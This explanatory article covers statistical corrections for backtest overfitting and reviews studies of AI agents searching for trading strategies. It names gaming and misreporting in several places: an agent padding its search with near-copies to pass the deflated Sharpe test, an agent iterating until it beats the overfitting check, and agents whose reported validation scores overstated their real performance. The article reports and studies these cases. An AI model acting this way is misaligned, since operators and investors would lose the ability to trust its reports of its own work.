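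They justify the higher hurdle by the number of factors researchers have tried. They counted at least 316, most of them from the previous ten years, in a passage quoted by himaginary (2014) in *…そして期待リターンのクロスセクション*. If all 316 were worthless, about 14 would still have t-statistics beyond 2 in either direction, but on average fewer than one would be beyond 3. Researchers rarely publish their failures, so the real number of trials must be higher.

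Hou, Xue and Zhang retested 452 published predictors, also called anomalies, and 65% of them failed to reach even a t-statistic of 1.96, according to Systematically Biased's *Pockets of Replicability (Post#5)*. They gave less weight than many of the original studies did to microcaps, tiny companies that make up 60.7% of stocks but only 3.2% of the market's value. Microcaps are expensive to trade, so an investor could not have earned much of the return the original portfolios showed.

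In *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* (2023), Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen started from the 35% pass rate and changed the test one step at a time, using their own set of 153 factors. Kelly and Pedersen also work at AQR, an investment firm.

| Change to the test | Factors that pass |
|---|---|
| Hou, Xue and Zhang's result | 35% |
| Use a longer sample, 15 more factors and different portfolio rules | 55.6% |
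| Leave out factors that the original papers hadn't found significant | 61.3% |
| Test alpha instead of the raw return | 82.4% |
| Correct for the number of factors tested | 75.6% |
| Replace that correction with a model of all the factors together | 82.4% |

Most of the increase comes from the choice of data and portfolio rules and from the switch to alpha. Jensen and colleagues argue that alpha is the right measure because a factor counts as an anomaly only if market risk can't explain its return. A portfolio that buys low-risk stocks and bets against high-risk ones may have a raw return of zero and still have a high alpha. That is a good reason to prefer alpha when testing a theory, but an investor who doesn't offset the portfolio's market exposure receives the raw return.

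The last two rows of the table differ in how they handle the number of trials. The standard correction raises the significance threshold for every factor as the number of trials grows. The joint model shrinks every estimated alpha towards zero, but it also uses each factor as evidence about the others. If most versions of a value strategy have worked in most countries, another version is more likely to be real. Jensen and colleagues found that this extra evidence offset the shrinkage. A version of the model covering 93 countries also gave 82.4%. Their estimates depend on what they assume about unpublished factors, but a more cautious assumption lowered the US figure only to 79.8%.

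Chen and Zimmermann object to calling the low pass rate a failure to replicate. Only about 26% of the strategies that Hou, Xue and Zhang tested had been clearly significant in the original papers. When Chen and Zimmermann rebuilt 207 predictors using the original methods, the t-statistics matched the published ones on average, and 183 were above 2. Of these, 62 were below 3, so they pass the traditional hurdle but fail the one that Harvey and colleagues propose. A predictor that fails the stricter hurdle may still be real, since failing means only that the evidence falls short of a standard designed to exclude nearly all false predictors. Chen and Zimmermann read Harvey and colleagues' own estimates as implying that fewer than 10% of the published findings are false.

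*Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns* (Chen and Zimmermann, 2020) applied shrinkage to 156 portfolios to estimate how much luck inflates published returns. The estimate was 12.3%, with a standard error of 1.7 points. The estimate is small because the predictors' t-statistics vary far more than they would by luck alone. McLean and Pontiff's t-statistics have a standard deviation of 2.39, whereas those of worthless predictors would have one of about 1. Error therefore accounts for only about 1 of the total variance of 5.7. This rough calculation ignores failed predictors that were never published, which Chen and Zimmermann's method allows for.

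These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. A factor replicates in Jensen and colleagues' sense if its alpha is reliably above zero, even if the alpha is much smaller than first reported. Most published factors can therefore replicate even though the average return falls by 58% after publication. If luck accounts for about 12 percentage points of that fall, competition and changed conditions must account for most of the rest. Jensen and colleagues concede that the strongest factors fell somewhat more than their model predicted, which either competition or data mining could explain.

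The evidence that most of these predictors were real is strong, but it covers only comparisons between stocks. Predicting the return of the whole market is much harder. Each month adds only one new observation, whereas a comparison between stocks can use thousands of companies. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Goyal, Welch and Zafirov re-examined 46 variables proposed for predicting market returns and found that many don't hold up.

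### From human searches to automated ones

A mechanical search can find return predictors about as well as academics when a field contains many real effects. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann had a computer build 29,000 accounting ratios and select those with t-statistics above 2, without theory or peer review. After the sample periods, the selected ratios kept 51% of their original returns, compared with 53% for published predictors. Chen and Zimmermann describe another mechanical search in which 30% of 18,113 strategies had t-statistics above 2, when luck alone would produce fewer than 5%. An agent that searches the same accounting data could get similar results. An agent that tries to time the whole market has fewer real effects to find, so a larger share of its best scores will be due to luck.

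Chen and Zimmermann's argument that luck can't explain the published predictors also assumes that academics ran a limited number of trials. Of the 207 predictors, 74 have t-statistics above 4. A worthless predictor exceeds 4 about once in 16,000 tries, so finding 74 by luck would take around 1.2 million independent tries. Academics are unlikely to have made that many, but an agent could. An agent might not need that many, since it can reach 8 standard errors in 101 backtests by combining worthless signals. Most published predictors sort stocks by a single characteristic, which leaves little room for combining signals. Multi-style smart-beta indexes leave much more room, and they had both the best backtests and the sharpest falls.

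Competition may hurt an agent's strategy less than a published one. Falck and colleagues point out that investors' private ideas leak out slowly, so a strategy kept secret could avoid some of the fall in returns that McLean and Pontiff attribute to publication. Its returns could still fall because of overfitting or a change in conditions.

An investor can't use the 43% fall for published strategies, or the 73% fall for bank products, as a standard discount for an agent's backtest. Both figures are averages over searches of unknown size and leave out candidates that nobody published or launched. Liu calls the measured decay a lower bound for that reason. An agent's software can record every trial, including the failures, so its operator can estimate a discount for that search.

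## How can a score be corrected for the search behind it?

The best of many worthless strategies usually scores well above zero, so a score above zero proves little. Some corrections compare the winner's score with the best score luck would produce in a search of the same size. Others check whether strategies picked on one part of the record do well on the rest. Both kinds need information about the losing strategies.

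### The deflated Sharpe ratio

The deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and Lopez de Prado introduced, is the estimated probability that a strategy's true Sharpe ratio exceeds what luck alone would give the best of that many trials. The first step is to calculate that lucky score, which serves as a threshold:

SR₀ = √V · (expected maximum of N draws)

N is the number of independent trials and V is the variance of their Sharpe ratios. The expected maximum comes from the same formula as before, so for 100 trials the threshold is 2.53 times the standard deviation of the trials' ratios. The second step measures how many standard errors the winner is above the threshold and converts that distance to a probability:

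deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ( (SR − SR₀) · √(T − 1) / √(1 − skew · SR + (kurt − 1)/4 · SR²) )

T is the number of returns in the record. SR and SR₀ are ratios per period, so a yearly ratio must be divided by √252 if the returns are daily. Skewness is negative when the extreme returns are mostly losses. Kurtosis measures how common extreme returns are, and is 3 for a normal distribution.

For a strategy with a yearly ratio of 1.5 over five years of near-normal daily returns, the daily ratio is 0.0945, T is 1,260, and the square root in the denominator is 1.002. If this was the only trial, the threshold is zero and the strategy is 3.35 standard errors above it, which gives a probability of 0.9996. If it was instead the best of 100 trials whose yearly ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 × 2.53, or 1.27. The strategy is then only 0.52 standard errors above the threshold,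 and the deflated value is 0.70.

| Independent trials | Threshold (yearly) | Deflated Sharpe ratio for a score of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9996 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 1.27 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 1.63 | 0.39 |

The usual pass mark for the corrected value is 0.95, and the best of 100 trials would need a score of about 2.0 to reach it. An investor who doesn't know the number of trials can instead calculate how many would still let a given score pass. With this spread of ratios, a score of 1.5 passes if there were at most nine trials, and its corrected value falls below 0.5 if there were more than about 420.

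A deflated value of 0.70 means that if the strategy's true ratio were exactly 1.27, a five-year record would show 1.5 or more about 30% of the time. It does not mean that the strategy has a 70% chance of having some skill. López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd (2026), in *Sharpe Ratio Inference*, list confusing p-values with probabilities among five common mistakes. The shrinkage formula gives a better idea of the strategy's skill. The trials' ratios have a variance of 0.25, of which 0.20 comes from estimation error and 0.05, or a fifth, from real differences. If the average strategy has a true ratio of zero, the winner's expected true ratio is a fifth of 1.5, or 0.30. Its true ratio then has about a 93% chance of being above zero and almost no chance of being above 1.27.

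The original formula is also stricter than a test of luck needs to be. It divides by the standard error of a single strategy, but the best score of a large search varies less than that from one search to the next. If 100 ratios came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, the best would stay below 1.5 about 87% of the time. According to skills.sh's *Sharpe Ratio Non-IID Corrections*, a software implementation of the method, the newer version divides by the standard deviation of the maximum instead. That would raise the deflated value in the example from 0.70 to about 0.86, which is still below 0.95.

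Skewness and kurtosis hardly matter in this example because a daily ratio is so small. A skewness of −1 and a kurtosis of 10 would lower the result only from 0.70 to 0.69. They matter more for short records of monthly returns. The skills.sh page gives the example of a hedge fund with 24 monthly returns, a monthly ratio of 0.456, a skewness of −2.4 and a kurtosis of 10.2. The ratio's standard error is 0.21 if we assume normal returns and 0.33 if we account for the skewness and kurtosis. It rises to 0.38 if each month's return also has a correlation of 0.2 with the one before. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) points out that the original formula leaves out this correlation.

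The variance V can cause more trouble than either. If an agent pads its search with 300 near-copies of a strategy whose ratio was close to zero, N rises from 100 to 400, but the standard deviation of the ratios falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The threshold drops from 1.27 to 0.75, and the same score of 1.5 now passes at 0.95. An agent could do this without intending to deceive, by spending most of its time adjusting one unproductive idea. Extreme failures raise the threshold by widening the spread. The operator therefore needs to group similar trials before calculating N or V.

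### The probability of backtest overfitting

The probability of backtest overfitting is the chance that the candidate that scores best in sample ranks below the median out of sample. Bailey and colleagues estimate it with combinatorially symmetric cross-validation. The procedure makes no assumption about the distribution of returns, but it requires every trial's full series of profits and losses over the same dates.

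The procedure cuts the record into an even number of blocks and forms every combination that puts half of them in-sample and the other half out-of-sample. For each split, it picks the strategy with the best in-sample score and finds that strategy's rank out of sample. With four blocks there are six splits. Suppose an agent tried four strategies, with these percentage returns in each block:

| Strategy | A | B | C | D |
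|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 9 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| X | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Y | 0 | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| Z | −1 | −2 | 4 | 0 |

To keep the arithmetic simple, the score here is the sum of the returns rather than the Sharpe ratio. On the full record, W has the highest score, 9, compared with 7 for X, but all of W's score comes from block A.

| In-sample blocks | Winner and its score | Out-of-sample blocks | Winner's score there | Rank out of four |
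|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | W, 10 | C, D | −1 | 3rd |
| A, C | W, 8 | B, D | 1 | 3rd |
| A, D | W, 9 | B, C | 0 | 4th |
| B, C | X, 3 | A, D | 4 | 2nd |
| B, D | Y, 5 | A, C | −3 | 4th |
| C, D | Z, 4 | A, B | −3 | 4th |

The winner finishes in the bottom half in five of the six splits, so the estimated probability of overfitting is 5/6, or 83%. The published procedure divides the winner's rank, counted from the bottom, by the number of strategies plus one to get a relative rank r, then takes the log odds, ln(r/(1 − r)). In the first split, W is second from the bottom, so its relative rank is 2/5 and its log odds are ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.41. The estimated probability of overfitting is the share of these values below zero. Taking logarithms doesn't change which ranks are below the median, but makes it easier to see how far below they are.

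Bailey and colleagues recommend 16 blocks for most cases, which gives 12,870 splits. They put the estimation error at less than one percentage point, using a formula that assumes independent observations. But the splits all rearrange the same 16 blocks, so they aren't independent, and the true uncertainty must be larger.

They also applied the procedure to the 8,800 monthly rules tuned on a random walk, where the best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. The probability of overfitting was 55%. They then generated another random walk with slightly higher returns in the first five days of each month, so there was a real pattern to find. The best rule's Sharpe ratio was not much higher, at 1.54, but the probability of overfitting fell to 13%.

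A search through unrelated, worthless strategies should produce about 50%, since winning in-sample does not help predict rank out of sample. Another of the group's simulations gave almost 100% for pure noise, but only because they had shifted every strategy's returns to make its full-record ratio exactly zero, so any strategy that did well in one half had to do badly in the other. The group suggests rejecting anything above 5%, the traditional level for significance tests. By that standard, an investor would have rejected the seasonal rule at 13%, although the effect behind it was real.

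Because the procedure uses only ranks, it can miss a drop in absolute performance. Suppose trading costs take another 3 points from every strategy in every block of the four-block example. The ranks and the 83% stay the same, but the winner now loses money out of sample in all six splits. A search could also have a near-zero probability of overfitting because its winner reliably loses less than the others. Bailey and colleagues therefore also report the share of splits in which the winner loses money, which was 53% for the random walk and 13% for the seasonal rule.

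Ranks can also make a good search look bad. If all the candidate strategies are about equally profitable, luck mostly decides which one wins, and the winner will often rank below the median on held-out data, even though an investor would do well with any of them. Harvey and Liu, who proposed a different correction in *Backtesting*, give this as one reason to test whether each strategy makes money instead of comparing it with the rest.

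### Resampling the whole search

The economist Halbert White's Reality Check (2000) tests whether the best strategy in a search really beats a benchmark, accounting for every strategy tried. It uses a bootstrap rather than a formula for the expected maximum. The bootstrap creates artificial records by drawing at random from the real one.

In outline, the test first subtracts each strategy's average return above the benchmark, so that no strategy beats the benchmark on average. It then builds an artificial record by drawing short runs of consecutive days, using the same days for every strategy, and finds the highest average among the strategies. After about a thousand repetitions, the p-value is the share of artificial records whose best average is at least as high as the best average in the real search. If 40 of 1,000 do, the p-value is 4%.

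Using the same days for every strategy preserves the relationships between strategies. Two near-copies rise and fall together in the artificial records as they did in the real one, so the second adds almost nothing to the maximum. The operator therefore doesn't have to estimate an effective number of trials. Drawing runs of consecutive days also preserves much of the correlation between one day's return and the next. Computing time grows with the number of strategies, and the operator has to keep every strategy's returns.

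A good strategy can fail the test because the search also included many hopeless ones, even though they had no chance of beating it. Subtracting the averages gives a strategy that lost money every year an average of zero, so it can have the best score in some of the artificial records. If 1,000 independent strategies of this kind are added to a search of 100, and all have the same volatility, the expected best score by luck rises from 2.53 to about 3.28 standard errors.

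Peter Hansen's refinement, the test for superior predictive ability (2005), deals with this by changing how it centres the returns. A strategy that did much worse than the benchmark keeps its poor average in the artificial records, so it rarely has the highest average there. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) describes the gain as greater power, meaning a better chance of detecting a strategy that really works. The refinement matters for agents because they can easily generate bad candidates.

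### Haircuts and false discoveries

A common rule of thumb among investors is to halve any backtested Sharpe ratio. Harvey and Liu's *Backtesting* replaces this with a haircut, a discount that depends on the number of trials and the strength of the result. The simplest version converts the ratio to a t-statistic and then to a p-value. If p is the chance that one worthless strategy would do this well, the chance that at least one of N independent ones would is:

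adjusted p-value = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The last step is to find the Sharpe ratio that would give the adjusted p-value in a single test. In Harvey and Liu's example, a strategy has a ratio of 0.75 over 20 years, for a p-value of 0.0008. Adjusting for 200 trials raises the p-value to 0.15. In a single test over the same period, a ratio of 0.32 would give that p-value, so the haircut to the original ratio is 57%.

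The strategy with a ratio of 1.5 over five years has the same t-statistic, 3.35. With 100 trials, its adjusted p-value is 0.077 and its haircut ratio is 0.79. The haircut ratio is far above the 0.30 from the shrinkage formula because the two figures measure different things. The haircut ratio measures how significant the result is after correcting for the search, and it isn't a forecast.

Correcting for the number of trials reduces weak results much more than strong ones. With 50 trials, a strategy that buys shares with high earnings relative to their price loses half of its Sharpe ratio of 0.43. A strategy that bets against high-risk shares has a ratio of 0.78 and a much longer record, and it loses only 8%. Harvey and Liu conclude that halving every ratio is too lenient for ratios below 0.4 and too harsh for those above 1.0.

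Such corrections can control either the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of making even one false discovery, or the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of discoveries that are false. Harvey and Liu compare three methods on six strategies with p-values from 0.005 to 0.06. The table shows how small each p-value must be to pass at the 5% level.

| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg–Yekutieli |
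|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0034 |
| 0.0090 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0068 |
| 0.0128 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0102 |
| 0.0135 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0136 |
| 0.0450 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0170 |
| 0.0600 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0204 |
| Strategies that pass | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Bonferroni's method divides 5% by the number of tests and uses the result as the p-value limit for every strategy. Holm's method starts with the smallest p-value and moves up, dividing 5% by the number of tests still left at each step, and stops at the first failure. Both control the family-wise error rate. The third method controls the false discovery rate. It starts with the largest p-value and moves down until one passes, which here is 0.0135, then accepts that strategy and all those with smaller p-values. It also divides its limits by 2.45 (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/6) so that the guarantee holds however the strategies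 are correlated.

Harvey and Liu prefer the third method for finance because an asset manager can tolerate some false discoveries. They compare the family-wise standard to the one for a space mission, where a single faulty part can be catastrophic. The third method suits a fund running 50 strategies, which can absorb two or three worthless ones. An investor who will put all the money into the agent's single best strategy has more reason to want the stricter family-wise standard.

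Both error rates differ from the ordinary 5% significance level. In the hypothetical skills.sh example, one strategy in ten is real, and a 5% test on 24 months of returns detects 59% of the real ones. Out of 1,000 strategies, 59 of the 100 real ones pass, and so do 45 of the 900 worthless ones. About 43% of the strategies that pass are therefore worthless, even before anyone selects the best one.

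Stricter tests also reject more good strategies. For a strategy with a volatility of 10% and 20 years of monthly returns, Harvey and Liu calculate that the observed average return must be at least 4.4% a year to pass a single test. With 300 tests, the minimum rises to 7.4%, even under the more lenient false-discovery method. A strategy with a true average return of 6% would miss the first minimum about 23% of the time and the second about 73%.

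Simulations of mutual funds show the same problem. In *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou tested a false-discovery method that other researchers had developed to separate skilled funds from lucky ones. The method classified 65% of simulated funds with alphas of +2% or −2% as having zero alpha.

### What belongs in the trial ledger

These corrections depend on a complete list of trials. If an agent ran 1,000 trials but reports only 10, the strategy with a ratio of 1.5 gets a deflated value of 0.94 instead of the correct 0.39. Leaving out failed trials also biases the estimated probability of overfitting. Bailey and colleagues compare this to removing patients from a drug trial after seeing that the drug didn't work on them.

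A trial ledger automatically records every trial in a search. Gencay takes both N and V from a ledger of every refinement that produced a backtest, so neither value depends on the researcher's own estimate. He excludes only the rule he planted with access to future returns, because its enormous Sharpe ratio would have distorted V for the other trials.

A discarded draft counts as a trial if the agent saw its score, but not if the code crashed before producing one, because the agent then had nothing to select on. Changes to the test also count. An agent that keeps its rule but tests it with every combination of three start dates and two assumptions about trading costs has run six trials.

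Searches often score candidates on several measures, which complicates the calculation of V. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), a study of trading models, had logged 545 trials when it tested its pre-registered strategies. Most of the trials were scored on measures other than Sharpe ratios, such as prediction error, so the study used the theoretical variance of a Sharpe ratio instead of a measured one. The threshold came to 0.26 per day, or more than 4 annualized, and none of the strategies came near it. The threshold was high mostly because the test period was only 139 days. The ledger later grew to 1,620 trials, which would raise the threshold only to about 0.29 over the same period.

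Near-duplicate trials should be recorded too, but they shouldn't all count as independent. One option is to group trials with similar returns and count the groups. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) reduced 2,304 trials to nine groups this way. Its strategy had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.09 over 179 months. With nine trials, the threshold was 0.11 and the deflated value was 0.40. If all 2,304 trials had been independent, with the same spread of ratios, the threshold would have been about 0.25 and the deflated value below 0.02. The strategy fails either way, but a stronger one might pass with nine trials and fail with 2,304, so a report should give the result for a range of counts. According to CXO Advisory's summary, the approach assumes that the known backtests are close to exhaustive, so grouping can't make up for trials that nobody recorded.

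Trials by other agents count if their results could have been reported instead. Suppose a company has 20 agents run 50 independent trials each on the same prices, then shows an investor the best strategy any of them found. The correction should use all 1,000 trials, although the winning agent's ledger lists only 50. With a spread of 0.5, the strategy with a ratio of 1.5 has a deflated value of 0.79 for 50 trials and 0.39 for 1,000. If the investor had chosen one agent beforehand and would have accepted its answer whatever the other 19 found, only that agent's trials would count.

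The trials behind published ideas are harder to count. If an agent tries a momentum strategy first, it does so because researchers spent decades testing many ideas, often on the same prices, and wrote about the ones that worked. Harvey and Liu believe that researchers may have tried thousands of factors without publishing them, and draw these missing trials from a statistical model based on the published ones. An investor may have to guess the number of trials, but the guess doesn't need to be precise, because going from 100 to 10,000 independent trials raises the threshold in the example only from 1.27 to 1.93. Returns from after an idea's publication are a better test.

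### What a complete ledger can't fix

Even an accurate count of trials isn't enough if the agent used earlier scores to build later candidates. The agent that reversed the losers among 100 worthless signals and then combined all 100 has a ledger that correctly shows 101 trials, but its strategy passes every test in this section. The strategy's score is eight standard errors above zero, far beyond the thresholds for 101 trials. Its estimated probability of overfitting is also close to zero, because the agent used the whole record to choose each signal's direction. The combination therefore beats the individual signals in nearly any half of the record, including the half that is supposed to be out-of-sample.

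Bailey and colleagues recognise part of this problem. When an algorithm uses earlier results to guide its search, they advise comparing only the final result of each search. An agent that ran one long search would then have only one candidate and nothing to rank it against. Its operator can instead repeat the whole search on part of the record and use the rest to score whatever the agent picks. In the example, the agent would use half of the record to set the directions of the signals, and the combined strategy would have an expected ratio of zero on the other half.

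They also warn against using the probability of overfitting to choose a strategy. An agent that tries variations until the probability drops below 5% has overfitted to the correction, so the operator should calculate the probability after the search ends and keep it out of the agent's feedback.

None of these methods can check whether the backtest itself was right. They can't detect leakage, as Gencay's planted rule showed, and a backtest that leaves out trading costs would inflate returns in every block and every resampled record in the same way. The choice of backtesting software can also matter, according to *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting*. A strategy may pass every correction for multiple testing and still have a materially different Sharpe ratio when another program runs the same rule on the same prices.

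## What happens when AI agents search for trading strategies?

In several recent tests, an agent searched for trading strategies and researchers then scored the winner on data the search hadn't used. Most winners did much worse on this data than in their backtests. Some of the drop occurs because the winner was selected partly by luck, which a record of every strategy tried helps to correct for. Leakage can also inflate the backtest, either because the agent set up validation wrongly or because its language model was trained on text about the test period.

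Tests that guard against both problems are rare. Zhang (2026), in *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, audited 91 papers on language-model trading using criteria fixed in advance. Of the 75 that ran a trading test, 38 deducted no trading costs and only seven corrected a result for the number of trials. Another 23 gave a number of trials, but 13 of those counted repeated runs of one configuration, which doesn't measure the size of the search. Zhang sells research tools in this field and used language models to classify the papers, but he has published the classifications and supporting quotations so others can check them.

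### A search with approved tools and a complete ledger

Gencay built a system that deals with leakage and selection luck separately. Its agent can't write code and instead builds each strategy by calling tools that add a feature, such as a share's return over the past 252 days, combine features into a signal, and turn the signal into positions. The software checks every call against a list of approved features and settings and returns an error if the call doesn't match. No approved feature uses later prices, so the agent can't build a rule that depends on them. Gencay had to add by hand the rule that used the next day's return, and that rule passed every statistical test.

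The checks also made the search more productive. A comparison agent that wrote whole strategies without them failed on all 60 attempts because it used features or settings that didn't exist. With the checks, 99 of 100 strategies from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 were valid. Every valid strategy goes through the same backtest, which deducts trading costs and adds the result to the ledger.

In the main search, the agent worked through a list of hints such as momentum and low volatility, using 2017–2021 prices for 453 large US companies. After 102 trials, the best strategy bet against recent price moves and used trading volume as a second signal. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding all the shares in equal amounts. The threshold for 102 trials was 1.21, which gave a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.86, below the 0.95 needed to pass. From 2022 to 2025, the strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.18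 and earned a total of 4.7%, while holding all the shares earned 40.8%.

A shrinkage estimate would have predicted a fall of about this size. A threshold of 1.21 for 102 trials implies that the trials' ratios had a standard deviation of about 0.48. Estimation error alone would produce 0.45 on five years of data, so real differences account for only about 12% of the variance. If the average trial broke even, the winner's expected true ratio was about 0.2, and it was probably lower because most trials lost money. This estimate is rough because the agent used only 22 combinations of features and many trials were alike.

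The probability of backtest overfitting was 0.01, because it depends only on how the strategies rank against each other, and the winner reliably beat a field of mostly losing strategies. It also uses no data from after 2021, so it couldn't have detected a later change in the market.

Classic momentum, low-volatility and reversal strategies also did badly on the same shares. None that Gencay tested had a deflated value above 0.32, so there was probably little for the agent to find. A second search with Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 produced a winning strategy with a ratio of 0.44, which fell to −0.33 in the later years.

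Five shorter searches with gpt-4.1, of 18 trials each, are harder to interpret. All five settled on strategies that trade when prices break out of their usual range, and these made money in 2022–2025, with Sharpe ratios between 0.59 and 0.70. Gencay rejects them because their deflated values were at most 0.29. The 2022–2025 ratios are only 1.2 to 1.4 standard errors above zero, and holding all the shares gave 0.60 over the same period. Three of the strategies were also nearly identical, so these are not five independent successes. The strategies may be worthless or may have a modest edge, and four years of data is too little to tell which.

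### A search across funds, and who passed

Gencay then moved to 39 exchange-traded funds covering shares, bonds, commodities and currencies, where researchers have documented more lasting effects. The agent searched data from 2007–2016, and 2017–2025 was the holdout. The probability of overfitting was 0.80 across the 20 trials in the ledger. The winning strategy had a ratio of 0.37 in the search period and −0.23 in the holdout, when it lost 21%. This time the high probability of overfitting correctly signalled a poor result, although 20 candidates allow only a coarse estimate.

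A portfolio with random weights made 23% over the same nine years, so a profit on new data isn't enough to show skill. Gencay also tested his personal trading system on gold. It gained 34% in 2007–2016 and lost 13% in 2017–2025, while gold itself returned 257%. The ledger lists this system as a single trial, but he developed it during 2007–2016, so he may have made adjustments that the ledger doesn't include.

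Gencay treats a strategy as certified if the 95% confidence interval for its holdout ratio is entirely above zero. Only two of the seven strategies in the fund test passed, and both were passive: an S&P 500 fund, with an interval from 0.24 to 1.53, and an equal-weight portfolio of all 39 funds, with an interval from 0.07 to 1.46. He does not correct the intervals for the number of strategies compared. If seven strategies were worthless and independent, at least one would pass about 16% of the time.

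A Bonferroni correction for seven strategies would make each interval about 37% wider. The equal holding would then fail, and the S&P 500 fund would only just pass. The correction matters less for the S&P 500 fund, because investors had good reason to expect a positive return from it before the test. The correction would not make any of the agent's failing strategies pass, since wider intervals make passing harder.

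### Validation days that overlap

Gencay's agent could not choose how the software tested its strategies. In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki, 2026), agents wrote their own code and chose their own validation method, so the researchers could compare each agent's claims about its model with the model's later score. All three researchers work for Everesteer, which runs the platform and built the benchmark.

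The data covered futures contracts, with names and dates hidden. For each day, the agent received 178 features and had to predict how the contracts would rank by volatility-adjusted return over roughly the next month. The score was the rank correlation between predictions and results, averaged over four later years. Good models scored a little over 0.1. Four of Anthropic's Claude models each ran five times on each of ten prompts, which ranged from a complete recipe to "train a model which scores high".

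Of the runs that produced valid predictions, 162 reported a validation score. In 28 of these, the agent validated its model on randomly chosen days, and 26 of the 28 reported a score at least 0.2 above their actual score. In another 115, the agent trained on earlier days and validated on later ones. The median run in this group reported 0.009 less than its actual score, and only three, all by the smallest model, had large, unexplained overestimates. Even the 59 runs that also tuned their models on the later days overestimated by at most 0.037. Choosing between candidates on the validation data therefore did far less harm here than validating on randomly chosen days.

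Choosing validation days at random can inflate the validation score because neighbouring days have almost the same target. Each day's target is built from the returns 2 to 21 trading days later, so the targets for Tuesday and Wednesday share 19 of their 20 daily returns. The features change slowly, so they are nearly the same on both days too. If Tuesday is in the validation set while Monday and Wednesday are in the training set, a flexible model can match Tuesday to its neighbours and repeat their targets. It can't do this in a later year, because its training data contains no neighbouring days.

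When the prompt asked for a particular kind of decision-tree model, the median overclaim was 0.40 for Sonnet 5.5 and 0.45 for Haiku 4.5. The models they built had median scores of only about 0.06, roughly half the scores of those built by Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. A leaky validation score may have led the agents to choose settings that made their models memorise the days they were trained on and predict new days poorly.

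Purging and embargo are the standard protections. Purging removes every training day whose target overlaps with a target in the validation set. If validation starts on day 101, its first target uses returns from day 103 onwards. The target for day 82 uses returns up to day 103, so purging removes days 82 to 100 from the training set. An embargo leaves out more days next to the validation period, because slow-moving features and lasting market conditions can connect days even when their targets don't overlap. Everesteer's split leaves a gap of 41 trading days after the training data, about twice as long as a target takes to become known.

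Agents can avoid the leak if told how. One of the ten prompts specified validation on blocks of days with a gap between them, and agents given that prompt never overstated their results by more than 0.049. Some agents also noticed the overlap without being told. On seven of the less restrictive prompts, Fable never validated on random days, while Sonnet did so in 18 of 35 runs.

### A practice year that pointed the wrong way

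Validating in time order doesn't help if the agent trusts an unusual period. On Everesteer's platform, agents could see how their models scored on a practice year before betting virtual money on them in four later years. The practice year reversed the pattern of the longer history. In separate runs without betting, 96% of the valid models scored below zero on the practice year, while 98% scored above zero in all four later years. On the platform, the correlation between practice scores and later scores across 361 models was −0.62, so picking the model with the best practice score was worse than picking at random.

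The practice year misled even agents that had made no mistakes, because every sound model learned from the same long history and the patterns in that history briefly stopped holding. Testing more models couldn't reveal this, since they all shared the same error. At one of the company's hackathons, an agent checked how well individual features worked in the first betting round. Their performance there was moderately correlated with their performance over 25 years of training data (0.46), but uncorrelated with their performance in the practice year (0.00).

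Eight agents reversed their predictions because they had scored poorly in practice, which is the same as flipping a losing signal after a backtest. Five of them did so even though their own validation scores were positive. Of the 25 bets made on reversed predictions, 24 lost money, compared with 16 of the 714 other bets. The 25 bets aren't independent evidence, because they all depended on the same few years. If the practice year had been the start of a lasting change, reversing the predictions would have made money.

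None of the agents in these experiments beat the company's benchmark model. That comparison deserves less weight than the results on overclaiming, because the company designed the benchmark, the score and the deadlines, and chose its analyses after seeing the results. The study also found that agents running the same model tend to produce similar results. When Bencsik and colleagues gave eight Opus agents complete freedom, together they provided about as much information as 1.2 independent agents. An operator who runs many copies of an agent therefore gets fewer independent trials, and less protection from a shared mistake, than one who runs the same number of independent agents.

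### Choosing factors after seven rounds of feedback

Repeated feedback from a backtest can also lead to strategies that work on new data. *Report2Alpha-Bench* (Zhang, Yang and Meng, 2026) gave four models seven reports by Chinese brokers, each describing a way to predict share returns. Over seven rounds, the agent proposed factors, coded them and saw how they performed on data from 2022–2023. The 28 runs produced 3,897 factors that the researchers could score on data from 2024–2025. The score is based on the Sharpe ratio after removing returns from common styles such as company size and momentum. A ratio below 2 scores 0, and a ratio of 6 or more scores 100.

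| How the factors were chosen | Average score in 2024–2025 |
|---|---|
| Fixed rule, candidates from all seven rounds | 48.4 |
| The single factor with the best backtest | 41.0 |
| The agent's own choice | 35.9 |
| The 20 best backtests, each scored separately | 35.3 |
| Fixed rule, candidates from the first round only | 25.4 |

The fixed rule sorts the candidates by their Sharpe ratio in 2022–2023 and drops those below 3. It then works down the list and keeps each factor whose returns have a correlation below 0.6 with those of every factor already kept. It kept 3.8 factors per run on average. Part of the rule's advantage therefore comes from diversification, since combining several weakly related factors raises the Sharpe ratio even if none of them is better than the agent's choice. The agents were also following instructions to avoid frequent trading, which the score ignored. The results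 support combining several different factors, but they don't show that agents are bad at choosing.

The gain from 25.4 to 48.4 is more informative because both results use the same selection rule. The six later rounds supplied 90 of the 106 factors that the rule kept. But those rounds also added many more candidates, and no comparison run made the same number of trials without feedback. The gain could therefore come from the feedback, the larger search, or both.

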